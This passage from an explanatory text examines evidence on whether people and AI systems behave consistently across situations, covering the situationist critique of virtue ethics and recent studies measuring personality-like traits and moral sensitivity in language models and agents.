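For each type of situation, the researchers converted each child's behaviour into a standard score, where 0 is the average for all children and 1 is one standard deviation above it. Without this step, most profiles would look stable because nearly all children are more aggressive when teased than when praised. The researchers then divided each child's encounters into two sets and correlated the child's profiles of scores from the two sets. If the remaining variation were only noise, these correlations should have averaged zero.

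| Behaviour | Average profile stability, all five types | Three unpleasant types only |
|---|---|---|
| Verbal aggression | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| Compliance | 0.41 | 0.45 |
| Whining | 0.28 | 0.08 |
| Prosocial talk | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| Physical aggression | could not be calculated | 0.32 |

All four averages across the five types of situation were statistically significant. When only the unpleasant types were included, the averages for whining and prosocial talk were not significant. Physical aggression had no average across all five types because only one child was ever physically aggressive after praise from an adult.

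The Macmillan figure shows two children whose overall verbal aggressiveness was similar but was set off by different situations. Child 9 was far more verbally aggressive than others after a warning from an adult, but less aggressive than average when another child was friendly. Child 28 was most aggressive when another child was friendly, and not particularly aggressive after a warning. An average across situations would have hidden this difference, which a new counsellor would want to know about.

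The stability figures for individual children are imprecise because each comes from only five pairs of scores. Child 9's was 0.89 and child 28's was 0.49, but two unrelated profiles of five scores would reach 0.49 by chance about one time in five. The averages over all the children are much better evidence, and they show that patterns recur moderately for aggression and compliance and only weakly for prosocial talk. Each profile used only one of two sets of a child's encounters. If the sets were equal in size, the Spearman-Brown formula gives a reliability of about 0.64 for a verbal aggression profile based on the whole summer's 167 hours of observation.

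Stable profiles also lower the correlation between types of situation, because a child who reacts strongly to one type and not to another contributes to the interaction variance. Mischel and Shoda note that the more someone's behaviour follows such a pattern, the less cross-situational consistency one should expect. When they returned to the Carleton data, they found that profile stability averaged nearly 0.5 among students who thought themselves consistent and was negligible among the others. This fits their view well, but it is a reanalysis of one small group.

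### The CAPS model

Mischel and Shoda's explanation, the *cognitive-affective personality system* (CAPS), describes personality as a network of five kinds of mental unit: the categories a person uses to interpret events, their expectations and beliefs, their emotions, their goals and values, and their skills and plans for managing their own behaviour. Features of a situation activate some units, which activate or inhibit others until the person acts. People differ in how easily each unit becomes active and in how the units are connected.

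Suppose a man's partner looks at her phone during dinner. He interprets this as rejection, which leads him to expect that she will leave him. He becomes anxious and angry, and starts an argument. When a colleague looks at a phone during lunch, he doesn't interpret it as rejection, so he stays easygoing. His personality is the same in both situations. Mischel and Shoda summarise such a pattern as "if A, then X, but if B, then Y", and call it a behavioural signature. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some philosophers have used this model to defend the idea of character against the situationist evidence.

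The camp results support the claim that people have signatures. They are much weaker evidence for the network itself, because the observers recorded what the children did, not what they thought or expected. Webber's inclinations of different strengths could explain the same profiles. CAPS is also as flexible as Webber's account, so a real test of it requires measuring the man's expectations first and then predicting in which new situations he will be hostile.

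### How reliably can anyone measure a profile?

Few researchers can watch people for 167 hours each, so recent studies use repeated questionnaires in daily life. *Individual differences in contingencies between situation characteristics and personality states* (Kuper, Breil and colleagues, 2022) combined five studies with 952 people and 32,052 reports. In each report, people rated their current situation on the DIAMONDS dimensions and their current behaviour and feelings on the Big Five. An if-then pattern can then be expressed as a slope relating the two ratings. For example, a person whose extraversion rises by a full point for every extra point of sociality responds more strongly to company than a person whose extraversion rises by a fifth of a point.

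People's slopes differed substantially, but their average reliability was only 0.47 with about 34 reports per person. If reliability grows in the usual way with the number of reports, reaching 0.80 would take about 150 per person. The slopes themselves also seem to shift, since their stability over a short period averaged 0.43 even in a model designed to remove measurement error. Weekly averages, at around 0.9, are far easier to measure. The slopes had only weak and inconsistent links with people's average behaviour and trait questionnaire scores, so a tester can't work out someone's if-then pattern from an ordinary personality test.

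Nearly all of this work relies on one source of information per person, often self-report, according to *Individual Differences in Situational Contingencies as Personality Variables*, a project description by the German research foundation DFG. This may exaggerate the link between situation and behaviour, as with the students who sorted cards about their own day.

Two people who report the same type of situation may also have been in different circumstances. One child at a camp may have a single persistent bully while another gets mild teasing from friends, and their different reactions to "teasing" may reflect differences between the teasers more than between the two children. Bauditz and colleagues tried to separate what people encounter from how they interpret it. In one study, 189 people took part in standardised online group sessions, so that everyone encountered nearly the same thing.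 People's behaviour and feelings still varied with how they perceived the sessions, which suggests that interpretation matters.

In the other study, 1,596 people reported on their daily lives. The links between their perceptions and behaviour changed with company, place and activity, and some reversed. A slope estimated from daily life therefore reflects partly the person and partly where they go and who they are with. A tester who wants to know how someone reacts to a particular type of situation will learn more by putting them in standard versions of it several times than by estimating a slope from their daily life.

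## Judging an argument from test behaviour to character

The observers at the summer camp could report that a child became aggressive when teased, but they did not conclude that the child was cruel. Around 2000, the philosophers Harman and Doris did draw conclusions about character from behavioural tests, arguing that famous experiments in social psychology show that most people lack virtues and vices such as compassion, honesty and cruelty. Philosophers call this position *situationism*, after the movement in psychology that many associate with Mischel's 1968 book.

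In *The situationist critique of virtue ethics*, Sreenivasan (2013) distinguishes the two movements because the psychologists ran experiments and made no philosophical claims. Mischel complained in 1973 that readers had misread his book as denying that people are consistent at all, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, very few psychologists today would accept the psychological movement's claims.

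### The argument

The encyclopedia sets out the argument in a form that comes from the philosopher Christian Miller:

1. If most people had the traditional virtues or vices as global traits, suitable experiments would show most people behaving accordingly.
2. Suitable experiments do not show this.
3. So most people do not have the traditional virtues or vices as global traits.

Anyone who accepts the first two statements has to accept the conclusion. A critic must therefore show that the experiments were unsuitable, or that people with these traits might have behaved as the participants did.

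In some versions of the experiments, most participants behaved well, and Harman and Doris's complaint is about what made the difference between those versions and the others. An injured woman needs help equally whether or not a stranger is sitting nearby, so a compassionate person should help her in both cases. If most people help in only one case, they are not responding to her need in the way compassion requires.

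The conclusion is about most people, and Doris allows that a few may be truly virtuous. He also accepts that people differ and have local traits. But he and Harman think the experiments justify believing that most people don't have character, not just that evidence for it is lacking. Harman sometimes went further. Kupperman's *The Indispensability of Character* quotes his suggestion that character may not exist at all, which Harman later qualified.

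Harman and Doris then use their conclusion against *virtue ethics*, a group of moral theories that start from what a good person is like instead of from duties or consequences. Their main target is the version that goes back to Aristotle. Harman says it assumes that people have different character traits and that these traits help explain why they act differently. Doris argues that the experiments count against virtue ethicists if they claim to describe how people in general work. If they claim only to describe an ideal, the experiments do no damage, but the theory loses the lifelike psychology that made it more attractive than its rivals.

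### What the experiments found

The experiments include Isen and Levin's, with the coin in the phone booth. In Latané and Rodin's 1969 experiment, participants heard a loud crash and a woman's scream from the next room, followed by cries of pain. In 1973, Darley and Batson observed seminary students who had to pass a man slumped in a doorway on their way to give a talk. Some were going to talk about the Good Samaritan, who stops to help an injured traveller, but *An Aristotelian Critique of Situationism* (Kristjánsson, 2008) reports that the topic made no significant difference to whether they stopped. In Milgram's experiments, participants believed they were giving another person increasingly strong electric shocks for wrong answers.

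| What participants did | One set-up | The other set-up | Share who would act differently in the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helped to pick up papers | 88% after finding a coin | 4% after finding none | at least 84% |
| Helped the woman in the next room | 70% when alone | 7% beside a stranger who did nothing | at least 63% |
| Stopped for the man in the doorway | 63% when not in a hurry | 10% when in a hurry | at least 53% |
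| Gave the strongest shock | 65% when the experimenter insisted | 2.5% when nobody insisted | at least 62.5% |

The last column is calculated, since each person took part in only one set-up. If 70 people in 100 would help when alone and only 7 in 100 would help beside a passive stranger, at most 7 would help in both cases, so at least 63 would help when alone but not beside the stranger. This assumes that the two groups were alike and ignores sampling error, which is considerable for the 41 callers. Still, we can learn something about individuals from such experiments.

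The rates of helping in different situations don't show whether people keep their rank order. If 7 out of 100 people help when they are beside a stranger, those 7 could be the kindest of the 100 and the first to help everywhere else too. To find out, a researcher has to observe the same people in several types of situation, as Hartshorne and May did. Kristjánsson reports a correlation of 0.23 between their different kinds of test, such as cheating at games and stealing change from a table. People expect much more consistency than this. Doris cites a study by Kunda and Nisbett in which participants thought there was about an 80% chance that the more honest of two people in one situation would also be the more honest in the next. A correlation of 0.23 gives a chance of less than 60%.

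Some of these experiments have held up better than others. The phone-booth result has not replicated reliably, although according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many other studies have found a similar effect of mood on helping. Situationists also used to cite Zimbardo's prison experiment, in which participants playing guards mistreated those playing prisoners. That experiment has drawn such serious criticism that some people want it removed from psychology textbooks.

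Milgram's results remain the most troubling. 80% of participants went to at least 270 volts, when the supposed victim was screaming and demanding to be let out, and the average participant stopped at 360. When Milgram described the experiment to other people and asked what they would do, their average answer was about 150 volts, and nobody expected to go beyond 300. They thought at most 1% or 2% of people would continue to 450. But in a variation where two experimenters gave contradictory orders at 150 volts, participants stopped there or one step later.

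### A rate per event and a rate per person

Evidence from real conflicts looks more encouraging. In *Would I be helped?*, Philpot, Liebst and colleagues (2020) analysed security-camera recordings of 219 public conflicts in the Netherlands, South Africa and the United Kingdom. At least one bystander intervened in 90.9% of them.

That figure is a rate per event, so it measures how likely a victim is to get help from anybody. A claim about character needs to start from how likely each person is to help. The recordings showed an average of 16.29 bystanders, of whom 3.76, or about 23%, intervened.

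A large crowd can produce a high rate of helping per event even if each person in it rarely helps. If 16 bystanders each had only a 7% chance of intervening, independently of the others, someone would intervene in 1 − 0.93¹⁶, or about 69%, of conflicts. If each had a 14% chance, someone would intervene in about 91%, the rate the researchers observed.

We shouldn't conclude that the 77% lacked compassion, though, because once three or four others have stepped in, another person may only get in the way. The 23% may also overstate how many people helped, since the researchers counted actions as slight as a calming touch. PsyPost's *Cross-national CCTV footage reveals that bystanders intervene in 9 out of 10* adds that the recordings came from areas with many bars and nightclubs, where drink may have affected people's judgement of the risks. The researchers didn't follow bystanders from one conflict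 to the next, so the study can't show whether anyone helps consistently.

Other evidence casts doubt on how far the experiment with the injured woman applies elsewhere. *Bystanders and the Murder of George Floyd* reports that a review combining many studies found that the presence of other people does not discourage helping in violent or dangerous emergencies, and may even encourage it. Circumstances still matter in these emergencies. *A golden age of behavioural social psychology?* reports that people's social relationships help to predict whether they intervene, though a relationship is a much less trivial influence than finding a coin in a phone booth.

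### Hard situations and ordinary ones

The famous experiments are also a hand-picked set. They became famous because people behaved in ways nobody expected, so the set could exaggerate how easily circumstances change people's behaviour, as hand-picked quiz questions exaggerated overconfidence.

Doris has a good answer to part of this. Aristotle held that virtue concerns what is difficult, and that a brave person stands firm in the most frightening situations. *Character and Consistency* therefore calls a situation *diagnostic* of a trait if it is unfavourable enough that many people don't show the behaviour expected from that trait. On this view, picking hard situations is fair when testing whether most people have robust virtues.

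The answer doesn't extend to the broader claim, in *Lack of Character*, that a person's circumstances often predict behaviour better than personal factors do. How often this is true in ordinary life depends on which situations people meet and how frequently, and we can't learn that from four striking experiments. The book concedes some truth in the complaint that experiments are artificial, but argues that every other way of studying human life is worse. That may be so, but it is a reason to run experiments in more varied situations.

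### Sreenivasan's three faults

Sreenivasan (2002), in *Errors about errors*, accepts the data for the sake of argument and criticises the situations in which researchers collected them. He argues that the researchers ignored how participants interpreted the situation, included behaviour that had little to do with the trait, and overlooked that a virtue is a disposition to respond to good reasons.

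Construal is a problem in research on children. Kristjánsson reports that the psychologist William Damon doubts that Hartshorne and May's children regarded copying answers in a strange test as cheating. Children who asked a friend for an answer may have seen this as friendship and cooperation. If so, counting such a child as dishonest in one situation and honest in another would create an inconsistency that exists only in the researchers' scoring.

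However, failing to see the point of a test should not always excuse people from it. Montmarquet (2003), in *Moral Character and Social Science Research*, agrees with much of Sreenivasan's criticism but objects that noticing when someone needs help is part of being compassionate. Darley and Batson thought that some of the hurried students had not seen the man in the doorway as presenting them with a moral decision, and Montmarquet considers that failure itself a lack of virtue. Doris uses the same finding against philosophers who define virtue as a way of seeing the world rather than a tendency to act. He argues that if being late can stop people from seeing that a situation calls for a moral decision, their moral perception is no more robust than their behaviour.

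Harman's position faces a similar difficulty. He says that people with different character traits must be disposed to act differently when they perceive their circumstances in the same way. Kupperman replies that how people perceive their circumstances may already reflect their character. If one person sees a crying child as a nuisance and another sees a child who needs comfort, it would be odd to attribute the difference to their situations and say that their characters could be the same.

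Whether a misreading excuses someone depends on what they got wrong. A child who has never been told that asking a friend is against the rules lacks information, but the hurried students encountered the same man as the unhurried ones, most of whom stopped. A tester can often distinguish these cases by showing the scene to people under no pressure. If these observers see that someone needs help, the participants could have seen it too, but if the observers don't see any moral issue either, the test is at fault.

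Sreenivasan questions the relevance of some tests. Some researchers counted children as dishonest for pocketing stray change, but he doubts that what people do with things they find is central to honesty. Kristjánsson makes a similar point about compassion in the phone-booth experiment, where leaving a stranger to pick up her own dropped papers is hardly a serious moral failing. This is a good reason to disregard that experiment, but not those of Milgram or Latané and Rodin, whose participants heard someone who seemed to be in severe pain.

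Defenders of character also have to avoid excluding too many cases. If honesty covers only large sums of money that plainly belong to somebody else, and excludes found coins, games and small lies, it begins to look like one of Doris's local traits. Sreenivasan can reasonably reply that every trait has central and marginal cases. Researchers can settle this by listing the central cases before collecting the data and then checking whether people behave consistently across them.

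Sreenivasan's remaining objection is that someone can have a good reason for not showing a virtue. Suppose a woman lies to a violent man about where his wife is hiding. A researcher who scores her as dishonest has misunderstood honesty. Montmarquet thinks this point is hard to deny, and a situationist can accept it. The question is whether participants in the famous experiments had such a reason.

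### Competing virtues

Several philosophers have argued that the participants in these experiments had competing virtues. Milgram's participants may have been both compassionate and obedient, and acted on their obedience. The seminary students may have been both kind and punctual. Those who sat still while a woman cried out next door may have trusted the judgement of the stranger beside them. On this interpretation, the experiments show which virtue people acted on, perhaps wrongly, but not that they lacked the other.

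In *No Character or Personality*, Harman (2003) rejects this suggestion, made by the philosopher Robert Solomon. Harman denies that traits like obedience and punctuality help explain the results. He also accuses Solomon of the *fundamental attribution error*, the mistake of explaining behaviour by people's traits while overlooking their circumstances.

Harman seems too dismissive of obedience. If Milgram's participants were both compassionate and obedient, we would expect them to stop giving shocks when nobody insisted, and nearly all did. We would also expect them to stop when one of two experimenters told them to, since they could then be compassionate without disobeying. A conflict between two dispositions explains these variations better than a general lack of concern for others.

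Explaining the behaviour of Milgram's subjects as obedience doesn't make it virtuous. A person with the virtue of obedience would know when to disobey, and someone screaming to be released is a very clear occasion for it. The defence also becomes empty if its supporters can name a suitable virtue after every experiment. They would need to show that the people who obeyed Milgram were also unusually obedient elsewhere. Doris says that attempts to explain who obeyed by differences in personality have not been convincing. This counts against obedience as a trait that varies widely between people. It doesn't rule out a strong tendency to obey that nearly everyone shares, because, as Doris points out, a disposition can be robust without distinguishing one person from another.

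### Embarrassment

The psychologists John Sabini and Maury Silver (2005) think that the prospect of embarrassment held people back in these experiments, and that they didn't recognise this motive. A participant who hears a scream while a stranger sits calmly nearby can't be sure that anything is wrong. If she rushes next door and finds nothing, she will look foolish. Milgram's participants would have had to tell a confident scientist to his face that he was doing something terrible. Sabini and Silver conclude that the prospect of embarrassment confuses and inhibits people far more than they realise.

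If Sabini and Silver are right, it is misleading to say that trivial features of the situation determined what people did. The stranger's presence seems trivial only if we ignore its effect on the participant. They can also explain several experiments by one widespread weakness. Kristjánsson describes their conclusion about Milgram as a local problem for our idea of character, which would leave people's conduct in other areas unaffected. Their explanation also fits the evidence from dangerous emergencies, such as two men fighting in the street, where bystanders don't need to worry that they imagined the emergency.

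Situationists reply that people still fail to act as they think they should, and don't know why. As Badhwar describes their view in *Reasoning about Wrong Reasons, No Reasons, and Reasons of Virtue*, features of a situation often trigger automatic mental processes that we can't control, and because we don't know the real causes of our behaviour, we can't claim to govern it by reason. Badhwar points out that almost every moral theory, not just virtue ethics, requires people to control their actions and act for the right reasons. If the reply succeeds, it is also a problem for the theories Harman and Doris prefer.

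Sabini and Silver better explain the experiments in which other people are present, but their explanation does little to support the hope that most people are compassionate. Someone who would leave an injured woman on the floor for fear of looking silly isn't compassionate, whatever they were thinking. Sabini and Silver accept that morally insignificant features of a situation influence what people do. Their account is also less plausible for the phone booth experiment, where the callers who found no coin had nothing to be embarrassed about.

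Luke Russell (2009) adds that fear of embarrassment can often make people do the right thing too. A man may return a lost wallet because his friends are watching, which doesn't make him more virtuous. A test with an audience may therefore make people look better or worse than they would alone, depending on what they think the audience expects.

### Consistency by the agent's own reasons

Kamtekar (2004), in *Situationism and Virtue Ethics on the Content of Our Character*, objects to the idea of character that the experiments test. In her view, psychologists looked for separate dispositions to behave in stereotyped ways, such as a helpfulness that operates regardless of what the person thinks, and she is not surprised that such dispositions explain little of what we do. In traditional virtue ethics, character is the whole of a person's motivation, including her desires, beliefs about the world,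 and most important goals and values. A virtuous person has brought these into harmony through practical reasoning. Other people fall short of this harmony to varying degrees, and so behave inconsistently.

Suppose a woman always tells the owner of a corner shop when he undercharges her, but never tells a supermarket. An observer who counts both as opportunities for honesty will find her inconsistent. But if she thinks undercharging matters only when a particular person will bear the loss, she is consistent by her own standards. We may disagree with those standards, but we could still use them to predict what she will do at a market stall.

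People can nearly always find a principle that fits what they have already done. A tester who accepts such explanations afterwards can never find anyone inconsistent, just as Mia's tester found that she copied in every "tempting" test. To avoid this, the tester should ask the woman beforehand which features of a purchase matter to her, then observe her in shops she has not yet visited.

Milgram's experiments come close to passing this requirement, and the results reflect badly on the participants. People who predicted their own behaviour were describing their own standards, and they expected to stop at about 150 volts. Different people later gave the shocks, but there is no reason to think that the two groups had very different values. The participants' distress is further evidence. An observer saw a confident businessman become a trembling, stuttering wreck within 20 minutes. The businessman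 muttered that he wanted it to stop but obeyed to the end, so he was not acting consistently on reasons that the experimenters had failed to understand.

Kamtekar can accept all of this, because she expects most people's motives to conflict. Her account is therefore a good defence of the idea that people have characters worth studying, but not of the claim that most of those characters are virtuous. Doris would add that conduct matters in the end, however admirable someone's inner life is.

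Montmarquet argues that character partly determines which situations people get into. In his example, he pays his bills on the first of each month, while his richer neighbour goes into debt by spending money on mistresses. Montmarquet might do no better in the neighbour's position, but he has so far kept himself out of it. An experimenter who assigns people to situations at random removes this part of character from the test.

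Doris agrees about the behaviour but draws a different lesson. He imagines someone whose spouse is away and who is invited to dinner by a colleague they have long flirted with. A person who relies on good character will go, confident that nothing will happen, while someone who has learned from Milgram will stay at home. Doris takes this to show the value of attending to situations instead of trusting in character. But reliably staying at home for the sake of one's marriage, in this and similar cases, looks very much like a trait. The two sides are closer here than they appear, and neither can support its view with experiments that give participants no chance to avoid the temptation.

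### If most people are not virtuous

Many defenders of Aristotle accept that most people lack the virtues but deny that this is a problem for his theory. Plato and Aristotle both thought virtue was rare. A theory of what a good person is like can be correct even if few people are good, just as a theory of healthy eating can be correct even if most people eat badly.

This *rarity reply* answers the claim that the experiments refute virtue ethics as a moral theory, but it gives up the claim that the traditional virtues explain how most people behave. Doris doubts that virtue ethicists can give this up, since they usually say that education can produce good character and that character helps to explain conduct. Alfano (2013), in *Identifying and Defending the Hard Core of Virtue Ethics*, likewise argues that the theory makes substantial empirical assumptions about how people behave. A theory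 that offers only an ideal can survive, but its supporters then need to show that thinking about the ideal makes people behave better. At Doris's imaginary dinner, anyone without perfect self-control would be making a mistake by imitating someone who has it.

Nancy Snow and Daniel Russell use CAPS, Mischel and Shoda's model of personality, to defend Aristotle. If a trait is a group of connected beliefs, desires and goals, it can be active in situations that look different to an observer. Someone who feels criticised may become defensive both in the office and at a bowling alley. The model allows for global traits, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that it doesn't show that most people have them, or that the traits they have are virtues. Harman and Doris could accept most of the model. The psychologist John Johnson complained in 1999 that it mainly renames what common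 sense already calls beliefs, desires and abilities.

Miller thinks that most people have *mixed traits*, which are global but neither good enough to be virtues nor bad enough to be vices. A person might have lasting wishes both to help others and to avoid embarrassment. She would then help the woman next door when alone but not in company, and both wishes would affect her conduct in many other situations. Miller's account fits the famous experiments well, but to test it, as with Webber's account and CAPS, a researcher would have to measure both wishes in advance.

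Westra's *In Defense of Ordinary Moral Character Judgment* argues against Miller that people's judgements of each other's moral character converge on something real. If nearly everyone had mixed traits, most ordinary descriptions of people as honest or cruel would be false. Agreement between judges is some evidence that they have noticed a real difference between people, but weaker evidence that the difference holds across situations, because friends and colleagues may all have seen the person in the same few types of situation.

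Peter Vranas argued in 2005 that most people would behave admirably in many situations and deplorably in many others, and that we therefore can't call them good, bad or even something in between. Doris gives the extreme example of a doctor named Wirths, who secretly treated Jewish patients when this was illegal and later committed crimes at Auschwitz. Averaging test scores can hide such inconsistency. A person who is heroic in half of the situations and vicious in the other half may get the same average as one who is mildly decent in all of them, though nobody would want to treat the two alike.

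### Questions to ask about a claim of character

Suppose an employer leaves 100 job applicants alone, one at a time, with a puzzle and a sheet of solutions. A hidden camera shows that 30 copy. The employer rejects these 30 as dishonest and considers the other 70 honest. Several questions need answers before a reader can accept these conclusions.

- What did the applicants think the rules were? If the instructions didn't mention the sheet, some may have thought that they were free to use it. The employer could show the instructions to people who are not applying for the job and ask them whether copying is allowed.
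- Could an honest person have had a good reason to copy? It is hard to think of one here. It would be easier if the test involved a lie that protected somebody else.
- How difficult was it to behave well? If only five of the 100 applicants would be honest under almost any pressure, then 65 of the 70 who passed might fail a harder test. If a harder test let through only ten people, including those five, half of the people who passed would have the trait.
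- How many times has anyone observed the same applicant, and in how many types of situation? The employer has one observation of each, which can't establish even a local trait.
- Does the employer need a ranking or a guarantee? If different kinds of honesty correlate at about 0.23, choosing applicants who didn't copy may slightly reduce theft across hundreds of employees. It would not justify trusting any one of them with the safe, or calling any one of the others a thief.
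- Why did the applicants behave as they did? *Possibility of Virtue* argues that psychologists can't infer virtues from outward behaviour alone. Some of the 70 may simply have suspected that there was a camera. Observing people in other situations can help to reveal their motives. Montmarquet gives the example of a man who tells the truth only to members of his fraternity, and who evidently cares about the fraternity more than about the truth.
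- Could the applicants have avoided the temptation? Someone who knows that she finds it hard to resist might have asked the employer to take the sheet away. The test gave her no opportunity to do so, although in the job itself she might arrange never to handle cash alone.

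## How language models behave when the situation changes

A tester has to decide which parts of an AI system count as the agent, a choice that an employer testing a job applicant doesn't face. The agent could be the language model alone, or the model together with its standing instructions and its *harness*, the software that gives it tools, instructions and memory. Anything the tester leaves out of the agent becomes part of the situation.

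### The model or the whole system

Suppose two companies sell coding assistants. One puts model A in a harness that reminds it to run the tests before finishing, and the other puts model B in a harness without a reminder. This invented table shows how often each combination would run the tests:

| | Harness with a reminder | Harness without one |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 50% |
| Model B | 80% | 40% |

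The first company's product runs the tests 90% of the time and the second company's 40%. If the agent is the whole product, the two agents differ on this trait by 50 percentage points. If the agent is the model, only 10 of those points come from the agents, and the other 40 come from their situations. The second company could remove most of the gap by adding a reminder. Someone who tests only the two finished products can't split the 50 points this way, because each model appears in only one harness.

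Both definitions are reasonable. A customer buying a finished product needs to know about that product, while a developer choosing a model for their own software needs to know how the model behaves in several harnesses.

In *PTCBench*, Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave AI systems a Big Five personality questionnaire before and after telling them that they were in one of six places, such as a bar or a workplace, or had just been through one of six life events, such as a divorce. They tested GPT-4o-mini alone and inside two harnesses, CAMEL and AutoGen. Telling the model it was in one of the places typically lowered its conscientiousness score (maximum 60) by about 2 points when it answered alone, by 4 to 6 in CAMEL and by nearly 20 in AutoGen.

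If each combination of model and harness counts as an agent, the one using AutoGen is less steady than the one using CAMEL. If the model alone is the agent, it reacted to the same places in three very different ways, depending on the software around it. Yu and colleagues used each harness's default settings, so we can't tell which part of AutoGen made the difference. They also measured only questionnaire answers, and their paper is inconsistent in places, for example on whether stressful events help or harm a model's reasoning. The gap between 2 and 20 points is large enough to take seriously, but the study's smaller differences are not.

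### Unpleasant stories before moral choices

The philosophers' situationist argument relied on experiments in which a trivial circumstance changed what people did. Shaw, Hahn and colleagues ran similar experiments on language models in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026). They took 30 short stories and 30 images, in equal numbers of pleasant, neutral and unpleasant, from databases that psychologists use to influence mood. In one unpleasant story, a smelly drunk man grabs your sleeve outside a station. The researchers removed extreme events, such as a death in the family, because these might excuse someone from their usual duties.

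They then put each story before a moral choice, joined by the word "Later". In 687 of the choices one option was clearly right, such as helping the victim of a hit-and-run driver instead of ignoring them. The model had to answer A or B, and the researchers calculated the probability that it would choose the option that followed a moral rule. These are the averages for the clear choices:

| Model | No story | Neutral story | Unpleasant story |
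|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 96.2% | 75.7% | 66.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 98.0% | 98.8% | 86.1% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 97.6% | 97.9% | 95.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8% | 99.6% | 98.8% |

Shaw and colleagues emphasise that unpleasant stories can shift moral judgements by over 30%. That figure comes from Llama, whose score fell about two thirds as much after a neutral story about something like brushing one's hair, so any extra text seems to lower its score. Qwen provides better evidence that the mood of the story matters, because its score fell by about 12 points after unpleasant stories but did not fall after neutral ones.

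GPT-4.1's probability of breaking the rule rose by only about one percentage point, from 0.18% to 1.25%, but that made it about seven times as high. The increase is small for a single choice but could matter in a product with millions of users. Images had weaker effects than stories in the two small models that received them, with no average fall larger than about 1.1 points.

The stories may also have changed how the models interpreted the question. Each one describes what "you" experienced, and the prompt then asks what you would do. A model could take this as a request to predict how a person in a bad mood would behave, which would make the story relevant. When the researchers let Qwen reason before answering, its reasoning sometimes addressed what someone would be likely to do after such an experience. Reasoning reduced the effect but did not remove it. Telling the models to ignore irrelevant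 circumstances did not reliably help, and it made the effect larger in two models.

The experiment shows that irrelevant text can change a language model's moral choices, but it provides little evidence about the strongest models of 2026. Three of the four models are very small, with 3 or 4 billion parameters (the numbers that a model learns in training), and the fourth, GPT-4.1, dates from April 2025. We cannot assume that larger models are less sensitive to irrelevant text, since in some model families the larger version was more sensitive. The models also chose a letter in a single exchange, which is quite different from acting on a choice during a long task.

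### Habits in thousands of agent runs

Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, looked for traits in existing records of AI agents' behaviour. They collected 345,667 runs, or attempts at a task, from 21 benchmarks (published sets of test tasks). They removed runs that were too short or otherwise unsuitable, kept only models that had worked on at least two of 12 task categories, and sampled at most 30 runs for each combination of model, category and harness. This left 27,803 runs by 80 models in 50 harnesses.

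They described each run with 318 features. For 211 of these, another language model labelled every step with the kinds of action in it, such as planning or reasoning, and the researchers calculated how common each kind was and what tended to follow it. The other 107 came from software that mostly counts words of various types. To isolate the model from its surroundings, they subtracted the average effect of each task category and each harness. Each feature then had to pass three tests in turn:

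| Test | Minimum | Features left |
|---|---|---|
| Two random halves of a model's runs in one category give similar averages | reliability of 0.7 | 179 |
| Models keep their rank order from one category to another | average correlation of 0.3 | 118 |
| Enough of the variation between single runs comes from differences between models | 10% | 79 |

A factor analysis reduced the 79 features to six dimensions, four concerning wording and two concerning actions. On the action dimensions, "planful" models keep stating what they will do next, and "deliberate" models analyse what they have just seen before acting. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi K3 were among the most planful models, and GPT-5.1 was the least planful.

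Some of the researchers' labels are misleading. "Talkative" refers to writing in full sentences rather than giving long answers. "Responsible" refers to using words such as "we", "you" and "please", and models that scored high on it were, if anything, less successful at their tasks (a correlation of −0.31).

Zhao and colleagues describe the runs as collected "in the wild", which is fair in that nobody set up the tasks to measure personality. But every run comes from a benchmark, with tasks that researchers wrote or selected, and the sample balances successes and failures where possible. The models may also have recognised that they were being tested. We can't tell from these runs how often a model behaves in a given way for its users.

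The variety of tasks is also smaller than it appears. Terminal-Bench 2.0 supplied 14,296 of the 27,803 runs (51%), counting its official and community results, which the researchers list as two separate sources. Its tasks appear in six of the 12 categories, so two categories may contain tasks from the same benchmark. That should make it easier for a model's habits to carry over from one category to the other.

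A more basic doubt is that the researchers selected features for their consistency. They discarded every feature with a cross-task correlation below 0.3, so the rest were bound to carry over between tasks. The number of features they discarded is more informative. Of the 179 features that models repeated reliably within a task category, 61, or about a third, failed the cross-task test. Only a quarter of the original 318 features passed all three tests.

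Selection can't explain everything, though. If models had no lasting habits, the average correlations would have been near zero, and two thirds of the reliable features would have been very unlikely to pass. Many passed easily, such as the use of "we", which had an average correlation of 0.71 between categories.

To check their results, the researchers repeated the analysis twelve times, leaving out a different task category each time. They found much the same features and factors, apart from the weakest factor, so no single category produced the result. The repeats each shared eleven categories with the original analysis and therefore did not test the results on new data. A stricter test would choose the features using some categories and measure their consistency in others.

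Zhao and colleagues set the minimum correlation at 0.3 because correlations between people's behaviour in different situations rarely exceed it. But those human figures often compare single acts or short tests, while the study of models compares averages over many runs, which are bound to correlate more highly. It is better to compare single observations. Differences between models account for 24% of the variation between runs in how much planning they contain, while differences between people account for 18% to 33% of the variation in momentary ratings of their own behaviour. Planning was one of the features that were kept after selection, so this shows only that some habits of language models are about as distinctive as people's.

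The measurements have two weaknesses. Subtracting a harness's average effect works only if the harness affects every model and task alike, but in AutoGen the same model reacted far more strongly to some circumstances than it did alone. The labels for actions are also unreliable. On 56 steps that a person also labelled, agreement was 0.30 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and the labelling model found planning in 22 steps and the person in 11. If the labelling model mistakes a habit of phrasing for planning, a tested model could appear to plan on every task because of how it writes.

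### Coding agents and single runs

Banerjee and Raichura (2026), in *Measuring Cross-Task Behavioral Consistency in Language Model Agents*, compared single runs instead of averages. They used 9,191 attempts by six systems to fix problems in software, and their method has three steps:

1. Describe each run by 12 numbers, such as its length, its share of errors and how much of it went on editing files.
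2. Train a program to predict from these numbers whether the run succeeded, and work out how far each number pushed the prediction up or down.
3. Compare these lists of pushes between pairs of runs by the same system, where 1 means the same pattern and 0 means no similarity, and take the average.

| System | All runs, mostly on different problems | Repeated attempts at one problem |
|---|---|---|
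| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.77 | 0.56 |
| Llama-405B | 0.07 | 0.35 |
| Llama-70B | 0.07 | 0.31 |
| Llama-8B | 0.09 | 0.32 |

The sixth system, GPT-4o, scored 0.81 over all its runs, but it had only 116. The Llama systems behaved fairly similarly when they retried a problem but very differently when the problem changed, so only repeating the same tasks would not have shown how much their behaviour varied.

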